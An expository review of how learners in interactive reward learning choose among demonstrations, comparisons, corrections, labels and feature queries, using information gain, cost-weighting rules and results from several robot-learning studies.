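# Choosing which type of feedback to request next in interactive reward learning

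## The kinds of question, and how to score them against each other

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning and robotics in which a program infers what a person wants from what they do or say. It exists because people find it hard to express what they want as a formula that leads to good behaviour in every situation. In interactive reward learning, the program, called the learner, asks a person, called the teacher, questions. It uses the answers to build a reward function, which gives each possible course of behaviour a number, with higher numbers for behaviour the teacher would prefer. If the reward function is good enough, the learner can then plan behaviour that scores well on it.

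The learner can ask the teacher to show it the task, pick the better of two attempts, fix an attempt, or say yes or no. Most designers settle on one type of question beforehand and focus on choosing good questions of that type. In a smaller line of work, the learner also chooses the type of each question.

Choosing which type of feedback to request can save the teacher effort. Showing a robot arm how to clear a table takes real effort but rules out many wrong ideas about what the teacher wants, while a yes-or-no answer takes a moment and usually rules out few. Which type rules out more for the effort depends on what the learner has already learned, so the best type can change during a session. To choose, the learner needs a model of how people answer that covers every type of question, and a score that uses the same units for all of them.

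### A reward as a list of weights

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use a small example that is easy to keep in mind. A robot has to cross a room to reach a goal, and there is a rug in the way. One complete run across the room, as a sequence of states and actions, is a trajectory. Three numbers, the features, describe each trajectory: how far it goes over the rug, how dirty the rug gets, and whether the run ends at the goal. The reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is a weighted sum of its features $\Phi(\xi)$:

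$$R_w(\xi) = w_1\Phi_1(\xi) + w_2\Phi_2(\xi) + w_3\Phi_3(\xi)$$

A teacher who hates dirt but doesn't mind crossing the rug has a large negative weight on dirt and a weight near zero on the rug. The learner can compute the features of any trajectory, so it only has to find the three reward weights $w$ to learn what the teacher wants. Two numbers are enough to specify them, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any ranking of trajectories.

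The learner starts with a belief, a probability distribution over possible weights, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each answer. If $q$ is the query and $a$ the answer, then

$$P(w \mid q, a) \propto P(a \mid q, w)\,P(w)$$

After each answer, the learner raises the probability of the weights that made the answer likely and lowers the probability of the rest. This update depends on $P(a \mid q, w)$, the probability that a teacher with weights $w$ would give answer $a$ to query $q$. The learner can use any kind of query for which it can write this probability.

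### Five types of query

In a demonstration, the teacher produces a whole trajectory. In a comparison (many papers call it a preference query), the learner shows two trajectories and the teacher picks the better one. In a correction, the learner proposes one trajectory and the teacher changes it. For a binary label, the learner also proposes one trajectory, but the teacher only approves or rejects it. In a feature query, the learner asks whether some property of the situation matters.

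*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes three ways to teach a robot arm. The teacher can demonstrate the entire task by guiding the arm by hand, correct part of a motion by pushing and twisting the arm, or stand back and rank what it does. According to the paper, demonstrations convey the outline of the task and corrections convey the details. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) treat a binary label as a rating on the smallest possible scale, which has two values, while their own experiments use a scale of ten. They define a correction as a changed stretch of behaviour that is better than the original, though not necessarily the best available.

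This kind of reward learning first used feature queries to supplement comparisons. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), the learner asks for a comparison and then asks which feature was responsible for the teacher's preference. It treats both answers as evidence about the weights. In simulation, learners that asked both questions learned faster than those that asked only for comparisons. A laboratory study on driving style followed.

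The number of answers a learner needs can depend heavily on the type of feedback. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) gives an extreme case, in which the learner must find the one correct sequence of $L$ steps, with a fixed set of options at each step. If the teacher only says whether the whole sequence is right, the learner has to search the possible sequences, and their number grows exponentially with $L$. If the teacher corrects the first mistake each time, the number of answers needed grows in proportion to $L$. If the teacher demonstrates all the steps, one answer is enough for any $L$. With ten steps and four options at each, there are about a million sequences to search with right-or-wrong labels, compared with on the order of ten corrections or a single demonstration. These counts leave out the effort each answer takes the teacher, and the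 task has only one correct solution, which favors demonstrations.

### Every answer as a choice

A drawn path, a push on an arm and the word "no" look like different sorts of data. The contribution of Jeon and colleagues was a single way to read them, which they call reward-rational choice. Whatever the teacher does, the learner treats it as the selection of one option from a choice set, the set of all the answers the teacher could have given. A second ingredient, the grounding, maps each option to a trajectory, so that the option has a reward. The probability that the teacher picks option $a$ from choice set $C$ is then

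$$P(a \mid w, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, R_w(\xi_a))}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp(\beta\, R_w(\xi_c))}$$

where $\xi_a$ is the trajectory that option $a$ stands for. Better options are exponentially more likely. The rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher finds them. Suppose one trajectory in a comparison has a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 1. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher picks at random. At $\beta = 1$ the better trajectory wins 73% of the time, and at $\beta = 5$ more than 99%. The exponential form has some justification beyond convenience. Jeon and colleagues start from a teacher who on average falls short of the best option by some fixed amount, and they show that this distribution is the one that assumes the least beyond that.

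For a comparison, the choice set contains the two options shown on the screen. For a demonstration, it contains every trajectory the teacher could have shown, without listing them. For a correction, it contains every change the teacher could have made, each grounded in the trajectory that results from deforming the learner's proposal. Switching a robot off is also a choice, because the teacher could have left it running. The options are the trajectory up to that moment followed by standing still, and the trajectory the robot was about to take.

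The value of an answer depends heavily on the size of its choice set. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with the rug example. With an error-free teacher (very large $\beta$), picking one trajectory over another yields a single inequality between two rewards, which cuts the space of possible weights with one plane. In their figure, the comparison removes the weights that make going on the rug good. It gives no information about the goal, because both trajectories end there. A demonstration yields an inequality against every alternative path, so it also removes weights that favor dirty paths or paths that never reach the goal. The correction falls between the two. It is informative about the rug and the dirt but not the goal, since every corrected path still ends there.

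The query types can be scored on one scale because each supplies the probability of an answer given the reward weights, which is all the learner needs to update its belief. If the answers are independent given the weights, the learner can combine two demonstrations, a comparison and a label by multiplying their probabilities. Since every answer updates the same belief, the learner can also estimate, before asking any query, how much the answer will change that belief.

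When the choice set is implicit, the learner's designer has to guess it, and a wrong guess leads to wrong inferences, as Jeon and colleagues point out. Published models already interpret the same feedback differently. A model can treat a correction as the best of all possible changes or, more cautiously, as a comparison between the old path and the new one, and the first reading draws far more information from the same correction. Jeon and colleagues assume that a teacher who says "no" prefers the behaviour he or she had expected. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) treats the same "no" as a vote for all the other trajectories together. The common scale therefore compares query types only as modelled, and a model that overstates how informative one type is will make that type score too high.

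### Information gain

The usual score is information gain, the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty about the weights. The measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, in bits:

$$H(w) = -\sum_w P(w)\log_2 P(w)$$

For $n$ equally likely candidates it comes to $\log_2 n$, so sixteen candidates make four bits, and each halving of the field takes off one. Before asking, the learner cannot know which answer will come. It therefore averages over the answers, each in proportion to its probability under the current belief:

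$$\text{Gain}(q) = H(w) - \sum_a P(a \mid q)\, H(w \mid q, a)$$

That is the uncertainty before the answer minus the expected uncertainty after it. By Bayes' rule the ratio $P(w \mid q,a)/P(w)$ equals $P(a \mid q,w)/P(a \mid q)$, and with that substitution the gain becomes

$$\text{Gain}(q) = \sum_w P(w) \sum_a P(a \mid q, w)\,\log_2\frac{P(a \mid q, w)}{P(a \mid q)}$$

This version is the practical one because it uses only the choice model and the current belief, and a computer can approximate it by averaging over sampled weight vectors.

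Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, rewrite information gain as the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the teacher's own uncertainty when giving it. A query therefore scores well when the learner cannot predict the answer but the teacher can give it easily. Their example is a household robot learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking the teacher to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 splits the possibilities in half, but the teacher cannot tell the two speeds apart. This query has low information gain because the answer would be close to random whatever speed the teacher prefers.

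The value of a comparison depends on $\beta$ as well as on the trajectories and the current belief. If two equally likely candidates favour opposite trajectories, each by a reward gap of 1, the comparison is worth 0.94 bits with $\beta = 5$ and 0.16 bits with $\beta = 1$.

An older score, volume removal, measures how much probability the learner expects an answer to remove from its belief before rescaling. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a useless query, one that shows the teacher identical trajectories, maximises this score. They also compared volume removal with information gain in tests with people, 15 in simulated tasks and 12 with a Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 comparisons in random order, half chosen by each score. People rated the information-gain questions easier in every task. This is decent evidence for using information gain to choose among comparisons, but the study included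 no demonstrations, so it doesn't directly test whether information gain ranks a demonstration correctly against a comparison.

Choosing across types takes two steps. First, the learner finds the best query of each type, such as the most informative pair of trajectories to compare or the most informative single trajectory to submit for a label. Then it compares these queries and asks the best one, after allowing for the time and effort each takes. Fitzgerald and colleagues' algorithm works this way. In their set-up, the learner cannot choose its starting state, so the only demonstration it can request is one from its current state. If queries of the same type differ in time or effort, for example because some comparisons take longer to watch, the learner has to account for this in the first step too. Otherwise, it may discard the query that would have been best overall.

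### Three ways of counting the cost

The simplest rule chooses the query with the largest gain and ignores cost. Jeon and colleagues give this formula and remark that costs such as human time would be straightforward to add, but they don't specify how, and there is more than one way to do it.

One way to compare questions is to divide each one's information gain by its cost. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) gives this as the standard greedy rule for choosing among costly tests, where "greedy" means that the rule considers only the next step. In reward learning, the cost is the teacher's time, so the result is a rate in bits per second, and the learner can compare questions without assigning a value to a bit. But the rate doesn't determine when to stop asking, because a query that yields only a thousandth of a bit can still have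 the highest rate available.

Bıyık and colleagues instead maximise gain minus cost. The two must then be in the same units, so someone has to choose a conversion rate, such as 0.05 bits for each second of the teacher's time. Subtracting also gives the learner a stopping rule, which is to stop once even the best query has a negative score. The cost can also measure something other than time. In one of their experiments, it is a penalty on pairs of trajectories that differ in many features at once, on the grounds that people find it easier to judge a difference in one feature.

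Dividing a question's information by the time it takes can give a different ranking from subtracting a penalty for that time. Suppose a demonstration yields 2 bits and takes 15 seconds, while a button tap yields half a bit and takes 2 seconds. The tap has the better rate, 0.25 bits per second against 0.133. With a penalty of 0.05 bits per second, the demonstration has the better net value, 1.25 bits against 0.4. The rate is the sensible guide if the learner can keep asking for equally informative taps, because seven taps fit into the time of one demonstration. Net value is the better guide if only one such tap is available, or if the number of questions is what annoys the teacher.

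Bıyık and colleagues prove that stopping is optimal exactly when the best net value turns negative, but their proof compares stopping only with asking a fixed number of further questions. A real learner can decide again after every answer. Suppose four equally likely candidates remain, each yes-or-no question tests one of them without error, and each question carries a penalty equivalent to 0.85 bits. The first question is worth 0.81 bits, so under the rule the learner should stop. Yet a learner that continues until it finds the answer gains 2 bits and needs 2.25 questions on average, for a total penalty of 1.91 bits, which leaves it slightly ahead. The difference would hardly matter in most sessions, but it shows that a question can be worth asking because it makes the next one more informative.

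As a compromise, Fitzgerald and colleagues divide the gain by the logarithm of the cost. Their costs are 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a label. A demonstration has four times the cost of a label, but the logarithm of its cost is less than twice as large, so the penalty on high-cost types is mild. However, the ranking may change with the unit of cost, such as seconds or minutes, which doesn't happen when dividing by the cost itself. A cost of exactly 1 would also mean dividing by zero, because its logarithm is zero.

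### Sixteen candidates

The best type of feedback can change even when the teacher and the time each type takes stay the same. In this example, sixteen reward functions are equally likely and the teacher makes no errors. The functions form four groups of four, and all functions in a group have the same best path from the learner's current position. A demonstration takes 15 seconds and shows which group contains the true function. A second demonstration adds nothing, since the teacher would show the same path again. A comparison takes 10 seconds and halves the number of remaining candidates. A label takes 9 seconds and either confirms one candidate or rules it out.

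The initial uncertainty is 4 bits. A demonstration leaves four candidates, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so its gain is 2 bits. A comparison has a gain of 1 bit. A label leaves one candidate with probability 1/16 and fifteen with probability 15/16, so its gain is $4 - \tfrac{15}{16}\log_2 15$, or 0.337 bits. When four candidates remain, a label's gain is $2 - \tfrac{3}{4}\log_2 3 = 0.811$ bits, and when two remain, it is exactly 1 bit.

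| Candidates left | Demonstration (15 s) | Comparison (10 s) | Label (9 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 bits; 0.133 per second | 1 bit; 0.100 per second | 0.337 bits; 0.037 per second |
| 4 | 0 bits; 0 per second | 1 bit; 0.100 per second | 0.811 bits; 0.090 per second |
| 2 | 0 bits; 0 per second | 1 bit; 0.100 per second | 1 bit; 0.111 per second |

A learner that ranks questions by bits per second asks first for a demonstration, then for a comparison, then for a label. The comparison's information gain is the same at every step. The demonstration's gain falls to zero after the first request because a second one would add no information, and the label's gain rises because a guess at one candidate is more likely to be right when fewer remain. Ranking by gain alone would also pick the demonstration and then the comparison, but the label and the comparison would tie at the last step, where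 they differ only in that the label takes less time. Subtracting 0.05 bits from the gain for each second a question takes gives the same order as bits per second.

The whole session takes 34 seconds. Using only comparisons would take 40 seconds, using only labels would take about 76 on average, and using only demonstrations would never finish. Most of the saving comes from starting with the demonstration, and the final switch from comparison to label saves one second.

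The order is also sensitive to how long each answer takes, even when the teacher's wishes stay the same. If the demonstration took a little over 20 seconds, the learner would start with comparisons. If the label took 5 seconds, the learner would choose it right after the demonstration and never request a comparison. If the label took 11 seconds, the learner would never request a label.

The example's conclusion is built into its setup, but the early part of the pattern has also appeared in less tidy settings. Jeon and colleagues simulated a learner in eight grid worlds of 25 by 25 squares, four for asking questions and four held back for testing, and averaged the results over 50 true reward functions. Demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards quickly and then levelled off. Comparisons were slower but ended up more precise, and a learner that could use both was fast at first and precise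 by the end. The paper argues for information gain, but this experiment assumed error-free answers and scored each query by the size of the set of rewards it would leave. It used the average size for demonstrations and the worst case for comparisons, which somewhat favours demonstrations. The finding that demonstrations help most early and comparisons help most later is believable, but the exact point of the switch means little.

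Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, give a geometric reason for the same reversal. With a budget of five queries of one type, demonstrations left the smallest region of possible weights, because each demonstration provides many inequalities, while a comparison, correction or emergency stop provides one. With unlimited answers of one type, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Demonstrations in one environment, however many the teacher gives, show only which behaviour is best there. Comparisons can also rank two mediocre trajectories, so they can separate reward functions that share the same best behaviour but rank the others differently. In the example, the four members of a group are reward functions of this kind. The study gave every type the same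 number of queries and did not account for the teacher's time.

### What the score takes for granted

The calculation needs an estimate of the time or effort each type of question takes, and most authors make these estimates up. Fitzgerald and colleagues say their figures of 20, 15, 10 and 5 are illustrative, and so are the 15, 10 and 9 seconds used above. A few seconds either way can reorder the types, so a reliable ranking needs timings measured in experiments with human teachers.

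It also needs $\beta$, usually a separate one for each query type, because people may pick the better of two paths more reliably than they can steer a robot arm along the best one. Fitzgerald and colleagues set it to 20 for all four of their query types. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) estimates $\beta$ from calibration answers and finds that its value changes which type is most informative.

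Information gain measures how sure the learner becomes, so it can't show whether a feature is missing. If the teacher cares about noise and no feature measures noise, the true reward is not among the sixteen candidates. Every answer will still narrow the belief and count as information gained, but the learner will grow confident in the wrong weights. The problem is the same for demonstrations, comparisons and labels. Only a query that could add a new feature would help, and the two-step choice above has no way to value one.

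The last assumption is that looking one step ahead is good enough. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes the ideal as the best adaptive sequence of queries, in which each query depends on the answers so far. Bıyık and colleagues note that finding this sequence is in general NP-hard, which makes it impractical beyond small cases, so nearly everyone selects greedily. They claimed a guarantee that a greedy learner stays within a known margin of the most informative sequence. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) disputes that the guarantee applies. The guarantee rests on diminishing returns, meaning that a query can only lose value as other answers come in. This holds when the learner fixes all its queries in advance, but it can fail when the learner picks each query after seeing the previous answer, as these learners do.

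The sixteen-candidate example supports the objection. A label on the true candidate is worth 0.337 bits at the start, 0.811 after the demonstration and a full bit after the comparison, so its returns increase. Greedy selection can still do reasonably well. For error-free answers, Golovin and colleagues report a bound on a close variant of the rate rule that counts the probability of the candidates it expects to eliminate. Its expected cost is at most $\ln(1/p_{\min}) + 1$ times the best possible, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely candidate. For sixteen equally likely candidates that is a factor of about 3.8, which is reassuring but not tight. Greedy selection can do much worse when answers can be wrong. In the setting they use to model such errors, Golovin and colleagues construct cases in which greedy information gain has a cost on the order of $n/\log n$ times the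 optimum for $n$ candidates, because some tests are worth little alone but a great deal together. Those are worst cases, and ordinary teaching sessions may be very different. COIL, a planner described later, chooses its questions across a whole series of tasks instead of looking one step ahead.

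## Early robots that asked several kinds of question

Roboticists were planning learners that mix several types of query by 2011, years before Jeon and colleagues gave reward learning a common way to interpret the answers. In *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2011) proposed the same two-step choice across query types, weighing what each query would teach the robot against the burden it imposes. They also listed two considerations that a score in bits leaves out. People find some orders of questions more natural than others, so a follow-up on the same subject could get a higher score. Teachers also differ, so the robot could request more demonstrations from someone who guides its arm smoothly.

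The paper contained no experiment, but its worked examples show how one type of query can prepare for another. A robot learning to pour asks whether the height of its hand matters at the start. If the answer is no, it can move its hand to a position much higher or lower than any it has seen and ask whether pouring can begin there.

Cakmak and Thomaz studied robots learning skills, meaning motions such as pouring, and a later system learned which objects belong to categories such as "fruit". None of these robots learned reward weights or asked for a comparison of two trajectories. The results are therefore more useful for understanding which questions people ask and answer well, and how to write a rule for choosing questions, than for understanding how fast a learner can find a reward function.

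### What people ask when they play the learner

Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, worked with label, demonstration and feature queries. When their robot asks for a demonstration, it first moves its hand to where the teacher should start. In a feature query, it asks about an aspect of the skill, such as whether a bottle has to start upright.

In their first experiment, twelve people played the learner and an experimenter played the teacher. Two of the four tasks were about reaching an end state, such as stacking coloured circles into an abstract sandwich, and two were about movements, such as scooping and pouring. For each task, participants watched a video of two demonstrations, asked at least three questions, and then performed the task twice from new starting arrangements. They could replay the video and ask more questions at any point.

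They asked an average of about 41 questions each. Cakmak and Thomaz classed 82% of these as feature queries, 14% as label queries and 4% as demonstration queries. Most of the feature queries asked whether a feature mattered, whether it had to have a certain value, or whether it could have some other value. Only a tenth were open questions, such as how far to lower a block. Across all types, 81% of the questions called for a yes or no answer.

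The 82% should be read with caution because participants had already seen two demonstrations, which they could replay, so a third would have added less. The feature category was also broad, covering every question about an aspect of the task in general terms. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that people who have seen a task done twice mostly ask which parts of it they have to keep.

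They also used their hands, and on average 62% of a participant's questions involved interacting with the objects or the space around them. One participant held a block in several ways while asking whether the grip mattered. A robot can do the same, which is useful because many of its features have no everyday name. For example, it can turn its wrist back and forth and ask whether "this" matters, instead of describing rotation around an axis.

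### How people judged a robot that asked

In the second experiment, 18 people moved the arm of Simon, an upper-body humanoid robot, to teach it to pour cereal, add salt to a salad and pour a soft drink. After demonstrating a skill twice, the participant asked "Do you have any questions?" on two occasions, and Simon asked one question each time. Simon always asked label queries about the cereal, demonstration queries about the salt and feature queries about the drink. At the end, the participants ranked the three types, and the table shows how many put each type first or last.

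| Query type | Smartest | Least smart | Most informative | Least informative | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Demonstration | 2 | 11 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Feature | 13 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Only the ranking by smartness was statistically significant (p = 0.001). Cakmak and Thomaz also report that label queries were the easiest to answer, but with 18 participants that ranking could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), even though a label took about 3 seconds to give and a demonstration took 24. The participants did not agree at all on informativeness, partly because they understood the word differently.

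Feature queries were impressive but not always clear. The experimenter had to repeat the first query for four participants. Another participant could not answer yes or no to a question about pouring from different heights, because the answer depended on the situation.

The experiment measured participants' impressions rather than learning. Cakmak and Thomaz wrote Simon's questions in advance and used no learning algorithm, so the results can't show which answers would have helped most. Because each query type was paired with a different skill, a participant who disliked the salt task might also have rated demonstration queries lower.

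One finding that doesn't depend on opinions is that Simon's second label query showed a valid way to pour cereal that was far from every demonstration the participants had given. They probably hadn't shown it because the arm was awkward to bend into that position. In reward learning, a label query like this can correct a learner that wrongly rates the undemonstrated pour as worse. A learner will make that mistake if it treats a demonstration as the best possible trajectory, when the teacher just couldn't show the other pour easily.

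Cakmak and Thomaz advise designers to rely mainly on feature queries, but note that these are the hardest to generate automatically in a form people understand. They suggest label queries as the fallback. If a person answers "no" to a whole motion, the robot can't tell which part was wrong, so they propose that it perform one segment at a time and ask whether the motion is right so far.

### A fixed order against a calculated choice

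*Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries* (Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova, 2018) describes its algorithms as the first for choosing among such query types. The learner has to work out which objects in a particular kitchen the terms "main dish", "snack", "fruit" and "beverage" refer to. It describes each object by 90 features, such as colour, weight and distance from the refrigerator. For each term, it trains a classifier to estimate the probability that an object fits the term.

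These queries differ from the usual queries of the same names. In a demonstration query, the learner names a term and the teacher picks out an example, so there is no trajectory. In a label query, the learner picks an object and the teacher says which term fits. In the feature query, the teacher selects the features that help tell the four categories apart. The learner can make this query only once, and afterwards it ignores every other feature.

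The rule-based strategy has three versions, which all begin with the feature query. One then asks only for demonstrations and another only for labels. The third asks for eight demonstrations and then for labels, while trying to collect equal numbers of examples for each term. This order follows standard practice in machine learning. The number of examples a classifier needs can grow exponentially with the number of features, so it helps to discard features first. A few examples chosen by the teacher then give the classifiers a reasonable start, and the learner can go on to ask about the objects whose labels are least certain.

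These rules need only an order, a number of demonstrations, and the classifiers' uncertainty about each object in view. But a robot following them never compares the value of a label with that of a demonstration, and it asks something on every turn, even when the answer is unlikely to help.

The decision-theoretic strategy makes that comparison. It starts from a utility, a number for how well the learning is going in its current state $s$:

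$$U(s) = w_1 D(s) + w_2 B(s)$$

$D$ measures how sharply the classifiers separate the objects. For each term, the learner takes the probability of the best-fitting object in view, subtracts the probability of the worst-fitting one, and averages the results over the four terms. $B$ measures how evenly the examples are spread across the terms, and equals the number of examples of the rarest term divided by the number of the most common.

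On each turn the learner goes through every query it could make. For each possible answer $a$ to a query $q$, it retrains the classifiers as if the teacher had given that answer, and computes the utility of the resulting state $s_{q,a}$. It then averages over the answers:

$$EU(q) = \sum_a P(a \mid q)\, U(s_{q,a})$$

It asks the query with the highest average, but only if that average is above the current utility. Otherwise it says nothing and waits for the next turn.

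So this learner needs a list of possible answers to every query and a probability for each. For a demonstration the answers are the objects in view, and for a label they are the four terms. The feature query has $2^{90}$ possible answers, one for each subset of the features, so the learner instead runs automatic feature selection once per term and treats the four results as the only answers, all equally likely.

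The averaging works the same way as for information gain, but the quantity being averaged is different. $D$ is higher when a classifier gives very different probabilities to different objects, whether or not those probabilities are right. The designer also has to choose the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and this version does not account for the burden on the teacher.

Suppose the learner has four snacks, four fruits, three beverages and two main dishes, so the balance term $B$ is 2/4, or 0.5. Asking for an example of a main dish raises $B$ to 0.75, while asking for the label of an object that is equally likely to belong to any category raises the expected $B$ to only 0.51. Because a demonstration query lets the learner name the category and carries no extra penalty, one would expect the learner to ask for demonstrations often. They made up 32% to 52% of its questions, depending on the task and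 how fast the scene changed, compared with 13% to 20% for the rules. Bullard and colleagues consider this a limitation because demonstrations take the teacher more effort.

### What the comparison showed

Bullard and colleagues tested the strategies on images of objects, and one of the authors answered every question. The first task, packing a lunchbox, had 55 objects that never changed form, and the learner could ask 40 questions. The second task, preparing lunch, had 12 objects and allowed 60 questions. Some of these objects changed form, such as pasta that went from box to pot to bowl. One baseline learner asked only for demonstrations and another asked only for labels, both using features chosen by an algorithm. A further learner picked queries of all types at random.

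In the lunchbox task, the rule-based and decision-theoretic learners levelled off after about 20 questions. The two baselines took about 40 questions to level off and still performed worse. In the lunch task, both kinds of learner outperformed the baselines throughout.

Most of this advantage seems to come from the single feature query. The random learner did about as well as the baselines in the lunchbox task, but in the lunch task it caught up with the better strategies after about 30 questions. Bullard and colleagues found that in individual runs its accuracy jumped whenever it happened to ask the feature query. That query was one of 60 candidates in the lunchbox task and one of 17 in the lunch task. If every candidate is equally likely, the random learner has a 40% chance of asking it within 30 turns in the lunchbox task and an 84% chance in the lunch task. A designer can get the same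 benefit by adding one line of code to ask the feature query first. The evidence that mixing demonstrations with labels helps is much weaker, because the rules that used only one of the two after the feature query did about as well.

The calculated choice did no better than the rules when the scene changed on every turn, but it did clearly better when the scene changed only every 20 turns. In one run that the paper plots, this learner spread its 60 questions over 374 turns and asked most of them soon after a change. The other learners asked on every turn and finished after 60 turns, so they saw only three scenes. This learner saw about 19, which gave it far more varied examples. The gain therefore came from choosing when to ask, and probably not much from choosing the type of question. A rule that waited for the scene to change might have done nearly as well, but the experiment didn't include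 one. The comparison also counts only questions, although the teacher had to stay available six times as long for this learner.

The calculation also becomes too slow for a live conversation as the number of objects grows, because it requires retraining every classifier for every possible answer. Bullard (2019) points this out in *Managing Learning Interactions for Collaborative Robot Learning*, a thesis that includes this study.

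The method has the same structure as query scoring in reward learning, so it applies there directly. The case for an early feature query also seems likely to apply, because asking whether a feature matters amounts to asking whether its reward weight is zero. A teacher who rules out 80 of 90 features leaves ten weights to find, but this only works if the teacher understands the features. In an earlier chapter of the thesis, people selected useful features directly, and with little training data their selections beat the automatic ones. In follow-up tasks they failed only where most of the features were hard to interpret. The figures of 20 and 40 questions don't apply to reward learning, since they describe how quickly a program learns to sort objects into four categories.

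### An order that depends on the task

All of Bullard and colleagues' rules use the same order whatever the task, and a more recent study of people suggests that this may be too rigid. In *Task Matters*, Hu, Hou and colleagues (2025) observed 14 pairs of people, in which one partner knew how to do two household tasks and the other did not. The inexperienced partner had to organise a refrigerator and then mix cocktails to suit the other's habits and preferences, and could learn these only by asking.

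Hu and colleagues chose the refrigerator as a goal-oriented task, where the final state matters and the order of steps doesn't, and cocktail mixing as a process-oriented task, where the steps have an order. They recorded the questions and sorted each session by when the learner asked about the other person's preferences.

| Pattern of questions | Refrigerator | Cocktails |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences first, then other matters | 9 | 2 |
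| Preferences mixed with other questions throughout | 3 | 10 |
| No questions about preferences | 2 | 2 |

A general preference about where things go in a refrigerator settles many later decisions, so it is worth learning early. A preference about a drink may only come up at the step it affects.

However, "type" here means the subject of a question, such as quantity, location or preference, and not the kind of answer requested. A preference question in this study is something like "Should the vegetables go on the left?", which is closer to a feature query than to a comparison of two trajectories. The study had only one task of each kind, and every pair did the refrigerator task first. The learners had therefore spent a whole session asking about their partner's preferences before they reached the cocktail task, and this alone could have made them less likely to start that task with preference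 questions. The result is a reason to doubt that one fixed order suits every task, but it is too limited to establish the right order for each.

### Should a machine ask as people do?

One reason for a robot to copy the questions people typically ask is Cakmak and Thomaz's intuition that people will find them easy to answer. Human questions are mostly short, often come with a gesture, and usually need only a yes or a no. The questions people ask also match, to some extent, the ones that help a learner most. Participants in the 2012 study asked mostly about features, and the feature query gave Bullard and colleagues' learner its largest gain.

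People are not very good at finding the most informative question. In *Do people ask good questions?*, Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018) had participants ask questions in a game and scored these against an ideal observer, a program that calculates how much each question would reveal given the many possible states of the game. People asked sensible and varied questions but rarely the best ones. However, they strongly preferred the best questions when judging ones they had not written. This suggests that people have trouble thinking up good questions rather than recognising them, a problem a computer can avoid by scoring thousands of candidates.

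Part of the shortfall may be reasonable. In *Question Asking as Program Generation*, Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2017) found that their model of how people compose questions needed both informativeness and complexity to produce human-like questions. If people give up some information to keep a question simple, that could be a sensible choice when a teacher has to understand the question. It would still count as a mistake when compared with an ideal observer based only on information.

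Human learners also start with knowledge that a robot lacks. The participants in 2012 already knew what a sandwich was and could guess which features were worth asking about, while a robot with 90 features can't. But a robot can carry out an odd motion precisely and ask for a label, as Simon did with the cereal. Human learners therefore seem a good guide to which kinds of question a teacher can answer, but a poor guide to which one a robot should ask next.

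In *Active Learning within Constrained Environments through Imitation of an Expert Questioner* (Bullard, Schroecker and Chernova, 2019), the learner calculates the value of each query using a weighted utility with seven parts, including how much of its time and question budget it has used. A demonstration or feature query uses two units of the budget, and a label query uses one. The seven weights are hard to set by hand, so the learner uses reward learning to infer them from how an expert asked questions in three sessions.

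This learner was tested under time and budget limits that differed from those in the expert's sessions. It beat all the others in three of four conditions, and in the fourth, which allowed few questions and plenty of time, it tied with a version that ignored the limits. The expert was again one of the authors, so the study doesn't show that an ordinary person's questioning would be worth copying. The thesis gives question counts for only one run with a generous budget. In that run, the imitating learner asked 134 questions, while two earlier versions asked 22 and 9, and this difference accounts for much of its lead.

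## DemPref: demonstrations first, comparisons afterwards

The standard fixed order in reward learning comes from DemPref, which Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. The teacher first gives one or more demonstrations, and the learner then asks only for comparisons. Like Bullard and colleagues' rules, DemPref never weighs one query type against another during a session. The journal version of the work, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, gives a mathematical argument for DemPref's order, which Bullard and colleagues' rules lack.

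DemPref uses demonstrations to find the rough region where the true reward weights lie, then uses comparisons to search within it. Demonstrations carry a lot of information but are often poor, because a robot arm with many joints is hard to steer. People can more easily answer comparisons accurately, but each choice between two trajectories yields at most one bit. According to Palan and colleagues, a learner that uses only comparisons is slow to find the right region, but quick and accurate once it gets there.

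### Two updates to one belief

At the start, the learner treats all weight vectors of length 1 or less as equally likely. After demonstrations $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_L$, its belief becomes

$$P(w \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_L) \propto P(w)\,\exp\Big(\beta_D\, w \cdot \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Phi(\xi_l)\Big)$$

where $\beta_D$ is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations. Weights that give the demonstrations a high reward become more likely. Most experiments in the journal version set $\beta_D$ to 0.02, which makes the learner cautious. Suppose a demonstration earns 10 points more under one set of weights than under another. With $\beta_D = 0.02$, the odds shift towards the first set by a factor of only 1.2. With $\beta_D = 0.2$, the factor is 7.4.

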